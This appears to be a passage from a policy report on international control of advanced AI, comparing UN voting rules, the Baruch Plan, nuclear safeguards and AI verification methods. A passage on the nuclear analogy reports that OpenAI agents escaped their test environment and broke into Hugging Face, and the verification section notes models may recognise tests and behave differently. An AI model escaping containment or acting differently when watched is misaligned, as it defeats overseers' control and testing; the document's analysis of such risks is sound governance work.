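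Accounts differ on whether Russia was alone in objecting. Løvold blames Russia and the United States, and Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) adds Israel. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate stalling but thought the American delegation was looking for a consensus text. It also says that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, while China was among those that backed a new protocol or were willing to. If that is right, several other governments did not have to object themselves because Russia did.

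The convention does not clearly require consensus. *Majorities, Not Consensus* (Rosert, 2021) traces the practice to 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The UN's lawyers advised in 1995 that this set no binding rule and that members could choose another procedure. Rosert proposes a two-thirds majority of all parties, which would now be 86 states. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would have fallen short, but the hundred or so states that wanted binding rules in November might have been enough, depending on how many were parties to the convention.

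Rosert concedes that states are more likely to obey rules they have all accepted. She still wants to keep opponents in the negotiations, because hearing the same arguments year after year can gradually shift their position. The final night in Geneva offers little support for that hope. A vote would not have bound Russia or the United States either, since a protocol applies only to states that accept it, but a vote would have let the majority start writing a treaty in 2026.

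### What the OPCW gained and lost by voting

The OPCW shows that a disarmament body can make decisions without consensus. Its members must first seek consensus on matters of substance. If they fail, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and tries again to bring them to agreement. If that also fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

Member states used this rule in June 2018. At the time the OPCW could establish that chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but not who had used them. A joint investigation with the UN could name the culprits until Russia vetoed its renewal in late 2017. Britain proposed giving the task to the OPCW itself, and the proposal passed by 82 votes to 24 over the objections of Russia, Syria and Iran. The 82 were fewer than half of the organisation's 193 members but more than two-thirds of those voting. In April 2020 the OPCW team given the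 task issued its first report, in which it concluded that the Syrian air force was responsible for three attacks in 2017.

The vote divided the organisation. Russia and Syria rejected the team's authority. In November 2018 members had to vote on the budget, and the review conferences of 2018 and 2023 both ended without an agreed final document. The split continued in 2024, when the General Assembly passed its annual resolution on chemical weapons by 161 votes to 9, with China, Iran, Russia and Syria among those against, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*.

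But members were already divided before June 2018, and the attacks in Syria divided them more than the voting rule did. In November 2019 they still decided by consensus to add the Novichok nerve agents to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals.

The two-thirds rule worked against Russia because Russia had accepted it when it joined the treaty in the 1990s. An AI treaty could include the same rule, but the United States and China would know from the Syrian case that other members could outvote them.

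### How long control bodies take

The table below compares arms control agreements with some bodies and agreements that states created quickly. The starting points are partly a matter of judgement, since most proposals have forerunners.

| Body or agreement | Start | Text agreed or open for signature | In force or at work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | December 1953, Eisenhower's proposal | October 1956 | July 1957 | 43 months |
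| Non-Proliferation Treaty | December 1961, Irish resolution at the UN | July 1968 | March 1970 | 99 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980, working group in Geneva | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years, including 51 months after signature |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | January 1994, start of talks | September 1996 | Not in force | Over 32 years so far |
| Autonomous weapons talks | November 2013 | None | None | 13 years so far |
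| International Energy Agency | October 1973, oil embargo | November 1974 | November 1974, provisionally | 13 months |
| Financial Action Task Force | July 1989, G7 summit | No treaty | April 1990, first recommendations | 9 months |
| Nuclear accident notification | April 1986, Chernobyl | September 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months |

The nuclear test ban treaty shows that winning a vote may not be enough to bring a treaty into force. India blocked consensus on the text in Geneva in August 1996, so supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty takes effect only when all 44 states it names have ratified it, including India, the United States and China. An AI treaty that needed ratification by the leading AI powers would give each of them a veto at that stage, whatever rule negotiators used in the earlier ones.

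AI advances quickly by comparison. If negotiators needed as long as the IAEA's founders did, a new body would open 43 months after it was proposed. The length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months at the faster rate in the study that the UN's scientific panel cites. At that rate, it would double 10.75 times in 43 months, growing about 1,700-fold. If a system could complete a one-hour task when the body was proposed, its successors could complete 1,700-hour tasks, about ten months of full-time work, when the body opened. At the study's slower rate, a doubling every seven months, they could complete tasks of around 70 hours, a little under two working weeks.

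Even the slower rate is a problem for any fixed threshold. If negotiators banned systems that could do more than a week's work on their own, developers might pass that level before the ban took effect. A fixed limit on training compute would permit more dangerous systems each year, because developers learn to get more capability out of the same computing power.

Negotiators can put the purpose in the treaty and the numbers in an annex that is easier to amend. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the European Commission adjust the compute threshold. But amending an annex can still be slow. The first proposal to add Novichok agents to the chemical weapons list came in October 2018, and the change took effect in June 2020, about five doublings later at the faster rate. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has an emergency rule to avoid such delays.

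The trend comes from a particular set of software tasks and could slow down or speed up, so none of this is a forecast. The length of a task also does not measure how dangerous a system is. Applying the same calculation to the 79 months between the Irish resolution and the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a task that would take one person more than 400 years, which is almost meaningless. An AI treaty might also take much less time than the IAEA did, especially after a disaster.

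### Speed in a crisis

States have cooperated much faster when something frightened them. Arab oil producers began an embargo in October 1973, and 16 oil-importing states signed the founding agreement of the International Energy Agency (IEA) 13 months later. They also chose an unusual voting rule. If the agency's staff found that oil supplies had fallen by 7 per cent, emergency measures would take effect unless a special majority of members voted to stop them. A deadlock among members therefore could not block the measures, as it could have under consensus.

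An AI agency could copy the rule, for example by making a pause on a dangerous project automatic unless members voted against it. But the IEA's founders were all oil importers with a common problem, and oil producers were not members. France thought the agency too confrontational and did not join until 1992. The quick start also did not guarantee that members would use the system, and they did not activate its sharing scheme in the next oil shock, in 1979.

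The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, was quicker still. The G7 created it in July 1989, and it issued 40 recommendations in April 1990. It added rules on terrorist financing seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It works by consensus, so consensus can be quick among a few governments that want roughly the same thing. But its recommendations are not legally binding, and it did not publish its first list of uncooperative countries until 2000.

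Both of these were small groups of mostly friendly states. The agreement on nuclear accidents is better evidence for universal institutions. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster, the IAEA's members adopted by consensus a convention that requires a state to warn others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it on the first day. It required little of them, since it did not limit reactors or provide for inspections. States did not adopt a broader convention on nuclear safety until 1994.

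These cases fit fairly well with Chatham House's finding that crisis responses work best where institutions already exist. The OECD housed the new energy agency, and the IAEA already had experts and meeting rooms when the Chernobyl reactor exploded. Within months of an AI accident, states might accept a duty to report such accidents, probably through an existing body. A duty to stop training a powerful model would require the leading states to give up far more, and none of the quick agreements required a comparable sacrifice from their members.

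## Why rivals distrust a body they do not control

Members gave up little in the quick agreements after the oil embargo and Chernobyl, so it mattered less who ran the bodies involved. Control would matter far more for a body that could stop an American or Chinese company from training a model. A government might reject such a body because it expects its rival to cheat or to steer the body, or because it expects the rules to hold back whoever is ahead while others catch up.

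### Cheating, steering and catching up

Fear of cheating has little to do with institutions. Two governments that signed a treaty with no organisation behind it would still each worry that the other was secretly training a forbidden system. Evidence that arrives early enough to respond to would calm them. Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each month of finding a secret project. A project that needs 24 months to produce a decisive lead has only about an 8 per cent chance of staying hidden that long, while one that needs six months has a 53 per cent chance. Inspections that are good enough for a slow technology may therefore be useless for a fast one.

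Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that states need evaluation and verification systems to assess frontier AI capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). These systems might reduce the fear of cheating, but inspectors could also spy.

A rival could steer a body through votes, money or appointments. Votes are the most visible route, but a large contributor can push a body away from a subject without winning a vote. When UN members approved the 2026 budget, the American representative welcomed a $570 million saving for his country and said the budget would direct money to "core mandates" (United Nations, *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026*). About six weeks later, the United States told the General Assembly what it considered the UN's core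 missions, and regulating new technology was not among them.

Appointments caused a dispute even on the UN's scientific panel, which has no power over anyone. Ukraine objected to a Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, saying he had close links to Russian institutions, including a managing role at a state-owned bank.

A rival would find it harder to steer the body if the leading powers had guaranteed seats, funding followed a fixed formula, and states could object to individual staff. The IAEA's Statute, for example, reserves places on the Board of Governors for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, so both superpowers could count on a seat. A stronger safeguard would require both the United States and China to agree to any serious decision, but then the body could never act against either of them.

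The leader's fear that others will catch up is the hardest to calm, because whatever reassures the leader tends to alarm the follower. The leader wants a limit to restrict its rivals at least as much as itself, and to take effect while it is still ahead. The follower sees this as an attempt to make the lead permanent. Better monitoring can reassure both sides about cheating, but no starting date suits both unless they are nearly level or the leader offers something in return, such as access to the technology.

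### The Baruch Plan

The United States and the Soviet Union had all three fears in 1946, when they negotiated over international control of the atom bomb, which only the United States then had. That January, the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up an Atomic Energy Commission made up of the Security Council's members and Canada.

The American position started with a report in March by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. It proposed an international authority that would control uranium and thorium supplies and run all the dangerous plants itself. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the other advisers who drafted it thought that inspecting national plants would not work, because inspectors would have to guess each government's intentions. If only the authority could run such plants, any other plant would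 be a violation, whatever its purpose.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the commission. Baruch kept the authority but added punishments, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them. Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet proposal five days later.

| Issue | American proposal, 14 June 1946 | Soviet proposal, 19 June 1946 |
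|---|---|---|
| First step | A treaty, a working control authority and agreed punishments | A ban on making, keeping and using atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | The United States disposes of them once controls work | Owners destroy them within three months of the ban taking effect |
| Know-how | Passes to the authority in stages | States exchange scientific information |
| Dangerous plants | The authority owns or manages them | Governments keep them |
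| Punishment | No veto for violators | Each state passes its own penal laws within six months, and the veto stays |

Under the sequence the United States proposed, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to a survey of raw materials and given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement had then collapsed, the United States would have kept its weapons and learned a good deal about Soviet industry. The Soviet sequence would have shifted the risk to the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before any inspector could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

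The quarrel over the veto was mostly about who would control the body. Baruch argued that punishment meant nothing if the guilty state could block it. But most of the UN's fifty-odd members at the time leaned towards the United States, and without a veto the Soviet Union could not have stopped them from acting against it. Gromyko told the Security Council in 1947 that his country could not count on the goodwill of a majority in the control body. Acheson thought Baruch had picked a pointless fight, because if a great power broke the treaty and built bombs, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were.

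Events outside the talks made agreement harder. Canada had revealed a Soviet spy ring in February, and the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote was not decisive because the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1947 Moscow offered periodic inspections of declared plants but still refused international ownership. It vetoed approval of the commission's work in June 1948 and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

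Historians disagree about whether either government meant its offer. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), argues that Stalin was determined to have a bomb of his own, and that a different American approach would probably have changed little. Gregg Herken, in *The Winning Weapon* (1980), puts more weight on American officials who expected their monopoly to last and saw no need for concessions. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither side would take the risks the other needed it to take.

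Bernstein's view fits the two proposals best. Each government asked the other to make itself vulnerable first, which a sincere but frightened government might do as readily as a cynical one. The Soviet ban would have required almost nothing of Moscow at first, because it had no bombs to destroy. American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb partly support Herken. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought it might take as long as 20 years, and an official who believed him would have had little reason to hurry. Leading scientists, however, expected it to take about four.

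### Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons

The main study of what this history means for AI is *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) by Waqar Zaidi, a historian, and Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance. They find that between 1944 and 1951 the shock of the bomb made people take seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the plan's failure to the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. They also warn that secrecy can prevent clear thinking within an organisation and destroy the trust that cooperation needs.

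The lesson about shocks partly applies to AI. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's high-level debate in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That summer, agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environment and broken into the software platform Hugging Face. But the atom bomb had destroyed two cities, while governments still dispute how dangerous AI is. The United States, the leading power, also proposed international control itself in 1946, whereas in 2026 it refused, and the proposals came from companies, UN officials and countries that are behind in AI.

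The lesson about secrecy seems to apply more fully. Hatz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord studied the wartime bomb project and found that Soviet spies got through its security. Secrecy can therefore fail to protect a lead and still make cooperation harder. AI companies also keep commercial secrets, which were hardly an issue when the American government owned its bomb programme.

The order of steps would probably be harder to settle for AI than for nuclear weapons, because the leader could not easily show that it had given up its lead. An inspector can watch someone take a bomb apart, but a company that deleted a model could keep a hidden copy of the weights, and its researchers would still know how to train another.

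The gap between the rivals is smaller now than in 1946, which could help them reach an agreement. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) think the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan because it saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. If the Chinese developers are only about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues guess, a limit would freeze a much smaller advantage than in 1946, which may make an agreement look fairer. But Hatz also cites a model by Stafford and colleagues (2022) in which closely matched competitors make a technology race especially dangerous, so a narrow gap may also make it riskier to have no agreement.

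An authority modelled on the 1946 Baruch Plan would also have to take over the most dangerous AI work. Unlike atom bombs, the systems it would control are sold by large companies and have many ordinary uses. The Baruch Plan also failed for several reasons at once, so it is hard to tell from its failure which of them an AI agreement would most need to avoid.

### What Washington and Beijing say

The United States let the resolution creating the UN's scientific panel pass without a vote in August 2025, but forced a vote on the panel's members on 12 February 2026. The Assembly approved all 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue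 a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

Part of her explanation was that the United States would not hand authority over AI to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". She also complained that the UN had not been transparent in choosing the panel's members, AP (2026) reported. Guterres replied that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The panel has two American and two Chinese members, so its membership gives little sign of Chinese control. Britain voted in favour but asked the panel to publish its working procedures, a less drastic way to address the same worry.

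France called the Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026 to discuss frontier AI and international security. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, asked states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global system of AI governance, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also spoke. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

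Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the speed of progress was no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. He told other governments to legislate for their own people, as the United States would for Americans. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* adds that he wanted the Council to share best practices instead.

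China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued for closer cooperation and better regulation. He also attacked efforts to form an exclusive "clique" in technology and make other countries choose sides, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Beijing worries that the United States would steer a small body, much as Washington worries that authoritarian members would steer a large one. Fu had also told the Council in December 2024 that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI (China Daily, 2024).

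In its official texts, China supports the UN but asks little of it. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, praises the panel and the Dialogue as platforms for communication, consensus building and cooperation. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members, China asked them to treat helping countries build their own AI capacity as a "core issue". None of this would require a Chinese company to stop training a model or let anyone examine it.

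The two governments have reached a narrow deal on AI incidents but have not moved closer on the UN's role. In October China published a "Xiong'an Vision" calling for AI rules centred on the UN, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site. The committee voted on Russia's draft in November. CNews reported that Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the text, which warned against a few companies and states monopolising AI. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

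Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN review before the real discussions had started, according to EconoTimes. Britain objected that the text did not have consensus. Russia had told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI must rest on consensus, but two months later it was content to win a divided vote. A government watching this would have good reason to doubt that a rival would keep to consensus once it had the votes.

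### Do leading states simply expect to win?

A simple calculation separates distrust of an institution from a leading state's wish to stay ahead. Suppose a government values winning at 100, a limit that everyone keeps at 60, and losing, disaster or a broken agreement at 0. Let p be its estimate of its chance of winning, d the chance that the race ends in disaster, and q the chance that the control body works as promised. It should accept the limit if

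60q > 100p(1 − d).

If the government sees no danger and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of winning, it should accept the body once its confidence in it exceeds 83 per cent. If it puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent, it should refuse even a perfect body, because that body is worth 60 to it and the race is worth 70. But if it also sees a 20 per cent chance of disaster, the race is worth only 56, and it should accept a body it trusts enough. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why reforming an institution may not persuade a government that is confident of winning and doubts the danger.

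President Trump's speech to the General Assembly the day before the Security Council meeting fits that description. He said that whoever wins in AI wins, and mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He also promised not to stifle the technology's growth. Kratsios likewise cited America's lead as a reason it needed no new global structures. If they meant what they said, more trustworthy inspectors would not have changed their answer.

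The vote on the panel is harder to explain this way, because the panel can only summarise research and so posed no direct threat to the American lead. Opposing it makes more sense if Washington distrusts the UN itself, or fears that a weak body will grow into a strong one, as the IAEA did. American allies in Europe and Asia, many of which also worry about authoritarian influence, voted for the panel. They have less of a lead to protect and their governments are friendlier to the UN, so it is unclear from the vote which difference mattered more.

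American policy has also changed faster than the UN or the American lead in AI. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, with China among the 123 co-sponsors, and a Chinese resolution followed in July. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reports that both passed by consensus. The UN had the same members and voting rules then, and American companies were already ahead. The change of president in January 2025 probably explains more of the shift in policy than either distrust of the UN or confidence in the American lead. But neither resolution was binding, so American support in 2024 doesn't show that the earlier administration would have accepted inspectors.

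Counter-offers would be better evidence, because a government that objects only to the institution should be able to name a body it would accept, perhaps one with different members, a veto or its own inspectors. The US government has offered to work with "like-minded nations" to encourage AI development, not to limit it. A government worried only about foreign control should also be willing to set limits at home. Trump has argued that the United States needs no new regulations specific to AI, although his administration briefly restricted two Anthropic models through export controls.

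Future events could help show whether self-interest or distrust better explains Washington's reluctance to accept international limits. If a Chinese company took the lead and Washington then began to favour such limits, even though the UN had not changed, self-interest would be the better explanation. Distrust would be more likely if Washington accepted binding limits from a body run by its allies while the US was still ahead. Tony Oweke, who helped negotiate the UN's AI bodies, calls winning American support for a larger UN role "an extremely uphill task" in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

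China's motives are harder to judge because nobody has asked it for a major concession. As long as the United States refuses, Beijing can support a strong UN role without putting it into practice, much as Moscow could propose banning atomic bombs when it had none. Asking China to let outside inspectors into a large data centre, on terms that would also apply to American ones, would be a much better test.

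## Inspection and the protection of secrets

Inspectors in a large Chinese or American data centre would have to see enough to catch a forbidden project, but anything else they saw could help the other country. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades, and many proposals for inspecting AI borrow from their methods.

### How nuclear safeguards work

A state first declares its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. IAEA inspectors then compare each plant with its declared design, because an undeclared pipe could carry material past the instruments.

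The plant's operator then keeps accounts of the material, much as a bank does with money. It measures what enters and leaves, takes stock about once a year, and works out

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 190 kg and counts 507 kg at the end. It should have 510 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, so a 3 kg gap deserves a closer look but may only be measurement error. At a bigger plant, measurement error alone can exceed 8 kg. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and a 1 per cent error on that amount would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs.

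Seals and cameras help make up for this. An unbroken seal shows that nobody has opened the container since the last measurement, and cameras cover the places that anyone moving fuel would have to pass through. They would not stop a theft but would probably leave evidence of one.

Inspectors also visit, sometimes at short notice, to check the records, count items and measure a random sample. The agency aims to detect missing material sooner if a state could turn it into a bomb faster, so its target is within a month for separated plutonium and within a year for low-enriched uranium.

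Inspectors look for undeclared activities by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths and sending the cloths to laboratories, which can identify tiny particles of enriched uranium. Removing every particle from a building is very hard.

The agency then draws a conclusion about each state every year. If a state has only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the agency can usually conclude only that declared material stayed in peaceful use. The agency also needs the wider access of the Additional Protocol to conclude that the state has no undeclared material.

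All of this equipment can be defeated, but it is meant to make tampering visible. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, Ansari (2026) argues that AI inspection should aim for the same standard rather than try to make tampering impossible.

### The matching steps for AI

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, adapt an IAEA framework to AI. Inspectors would have to confirm four things:

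- developers produced their declared models and outputs in the way they say they did
- those models have the properties the rules require
- known data centres have no unexplained computing time
- nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips

Anyone cheating would exploit the weakest check, so inspectors who did three of the checks very well and the fourth poorly would catch few cheats. The table shows how much of each practical task inspectors could accomplish.

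| Task | Possible now | Possible with physical access | No reliable method yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Spotting large data centres by their power use and heat | Counting the chips inside | Finding small or scattered clusters |
| Tracking new chips | Following trade records | Checking factory output and installed chips against a register | Tracing every chip sold before the register began |
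| Checking what chips run | Sorting workloads from a cooperative operator's records | Re-running samples of declared work; attaching sensors, which are still experimental | Catching an operator who skilfully disguises training |
| Examining models | Testing a model that the developer provides | Testing the weights on a secure computer | Proving that a model has no dangerous ability, or that no copies remain |

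A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders can learn little from its power use about what happens inside. Ansari notes that climate simulations and other heavy computing can look similar to AI training from outside, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use.

Chips could also help to prove their location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method can confirm that a chip is near a server, but a slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, and a disconnected chip won't reply.

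New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen plants making advanced chips in 2023, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory. Older chips are harder to track. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be roughly 5,000 chips, enough for what Baker and colleagues call a large-scale cluster, though the leading developers were already using far more.

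Checking what chips are running is much harder than finding them. Researchers have developed software that recognises AI training from a cluster's power, network and memory use. Ansari reports that it reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, which would still mean misjudging 500 jobs in every 10,000. The operators in these tests cooperated, and nobody has systematically tried to fool the software. Even if it made no errors, it could not show whether the training it detected was forbidden or permitted.

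Inspectors can check more directly by repeating some of the work. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and a record of the data it used. Inspectors pick a few stretches at random and run them again to see whether they get the same result. This can show that the declared training took place, but inspectors must also compare the computing time it needed with the total the data centre could have supplied. Otherwise the operator could declare one project accurately while running another in secret.

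A finished model may recognise a test and behave differently, and Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to the weights and training logs would not solve this problem. Baker and colleagues add that even if inspectors could prove that a model scored below a given limit on a risk test, someone would still have to show that the test measured the danger.

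### Why software resists accounting

Nuclear accounting works because stolen material, such as a kilogram of plutonium, is missing from the plant's stock. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the same kind of accounting would not detect the theft. The copy is also easy to carry, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

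Inspectors can count chips, but a register of chips would record equipment rather than what it produces, more like a count of a state's centrifuges than a measurement of its enriched uranium. The same chips can also be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon, and they would look the same in both cases.

Counting chips helps more to stop people from making a powerful model than to stop the model from spreading. Gomes cites research in which ten harmful examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to weaken a model's safety training. People can also run smaller models on ordinary computers, where data centre inspectors would not see them.

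Developers can also get round a limit on training compute. Ansari's examples include training a small model to imitate a larger one and running a finished model for longer on each answer. Developers can also spread training over several sites. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, so developers cannot yet use this method to build the most advanced systems in secret, but that could change.

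### Catching cheats and exposing secrets

Even if inspectors had perfect instruments, the inspected state might not want to let them in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a state that might arm in secret and a rival that can monitor it. Monitoring must be close enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the rival would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

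The conflict between transparency and security can be put in a simple formula. This is a simplification, not the model in the paper. A state accepts restraint if

R − S > q(1 − p)L.

R is what a state gains from mutual restraint, and S is the harm from the secrets it exposes. q is the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will cheat, p is the chance of detecting the cheating in time, and L is the loss from being cheated.

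Suppose R is 10, L is 100 and q is 0.5. If inspections expose no secrets, S is zero and p must exceed 0.80. If they expose secrets and S is 6, p must exceed 0.92. But getting p that high probably requires closer inspections, which may expose more secrets. If S then rises to 8, p must exceed 0.96. If S reaches 10, even certain detection is not enough.

Trust can make up for weaker inspections. If the state puts the chance of cheating at only 0.1, then with S at 6 it needs a detection rate of just over 0.60. The simplification treats S as fixed, which leaves out an important part of Coe and Vaynman's argument. In their model, the inspected state fears that its rival will use what it learns from inspections to break the agreement.

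Surprisingly, their model also implies that if monitoring exposed no other secrets, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because a state could open itself up until cheating was certain to be caught. That certainty is plausible for warships but may not be for AI, because an inspector with access to every room in every known data centre could still miss a copy of a model on a drive somewhere else.

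History gives some support to Coe and Vaynman's main argument. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could watch under construction, but not armies or air forces, because those limits would have required inspections. The British Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure reflects the importance of their cases, but it doesn't measure how much of the arming was caused by the trade-off between inspection and secrecy.

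Inspections could do AI companies great harm, because inspectors might copy their models' weights. Data centres also hold the work of many customers, so a search for one forbidden project could expose the secrets of banks, hospitals and armed forces.

### Why dual-use technology makes this worse

Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, but states have managed to control some dual-use technologies and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference by two properties of a technology: how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use, and its integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use it.

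Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and close inspection exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". They assessed 24 technologies and found that states had failed to agree limits on almost every one in this zone, including drones and cyber weapons.

Like AI, nuclear technology has civilian and military uses that are hard to tell apart, but inspecting it reveals little about a country's other secrets. It has a few specialised uses, often at separate sites, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the country's tanks or its car industry. This helps explain why so many states have accepted close nuclear inspections.

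By these measures AI as a whole belongs in the dead zone, since shops, laboratories and armies use the same chips and often the same models. But a treaty on advanced AI would not have to cover all of it. Baker and colleagues deal only with projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, and suggest the threshold could be as high as hundreds of thousands of chips. Only a few companies work on that scale. If they had to train their largest models at separate sites, inspectors could visit those sites without seeing much else.

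That would make frontier training more like nuclear technology, but it would burden companies that now use their data centres for many purposes. It would not help with finished models, which can run in far more places. Vaynman and Volpe also deliberately leave politics aside, so agreement in the dead zone is hardest but not necessarily impossible.

### The UN inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission in Iraq shows what can happen when a government uses inspectors to spy. The Security Council created the commission in 1991, after the Gulf War, to get rid of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme.

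The inspectors in Iraq supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, some of them empty, and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. They also used a form of material accounting to investigate the biological programme that Iraq denied having. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, and could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents, and after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month, it admitted putting them into weapons. Coe and Vaynman credit the defection with exposing the hidden programmes, but the inspectors had already found a good part of the biological one.

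The commission had no satellites or agents of its own, so it depended on governments. The United States lent it a spy plane, and national agencies lent it many of its inspectors. When it began listening to Iraqi radio traffic to find out how officials were hiding weapons, it needed foreign help to interpret the recordings.

American intelligence used this access for its own purposes. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that, without the commission's knowledge, American agents had also hidden listening equipment in its video monitoring system to spy on the Iraqi military.

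Iraq therefore had reasons to obstruct inspectors even when it had no weapons left to hide. The organisation that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes was also responsible for Saddam's personal security. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them could reveal to an assassin how he was guarded. Most of the visits Iraq obstructed were to such sites.

American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and Iraq refused to let the commission return. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a new body whose inspectors worked for the UN rather than for their governments. They first entered Iraq in November 2002, four months before the American-led invasion. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

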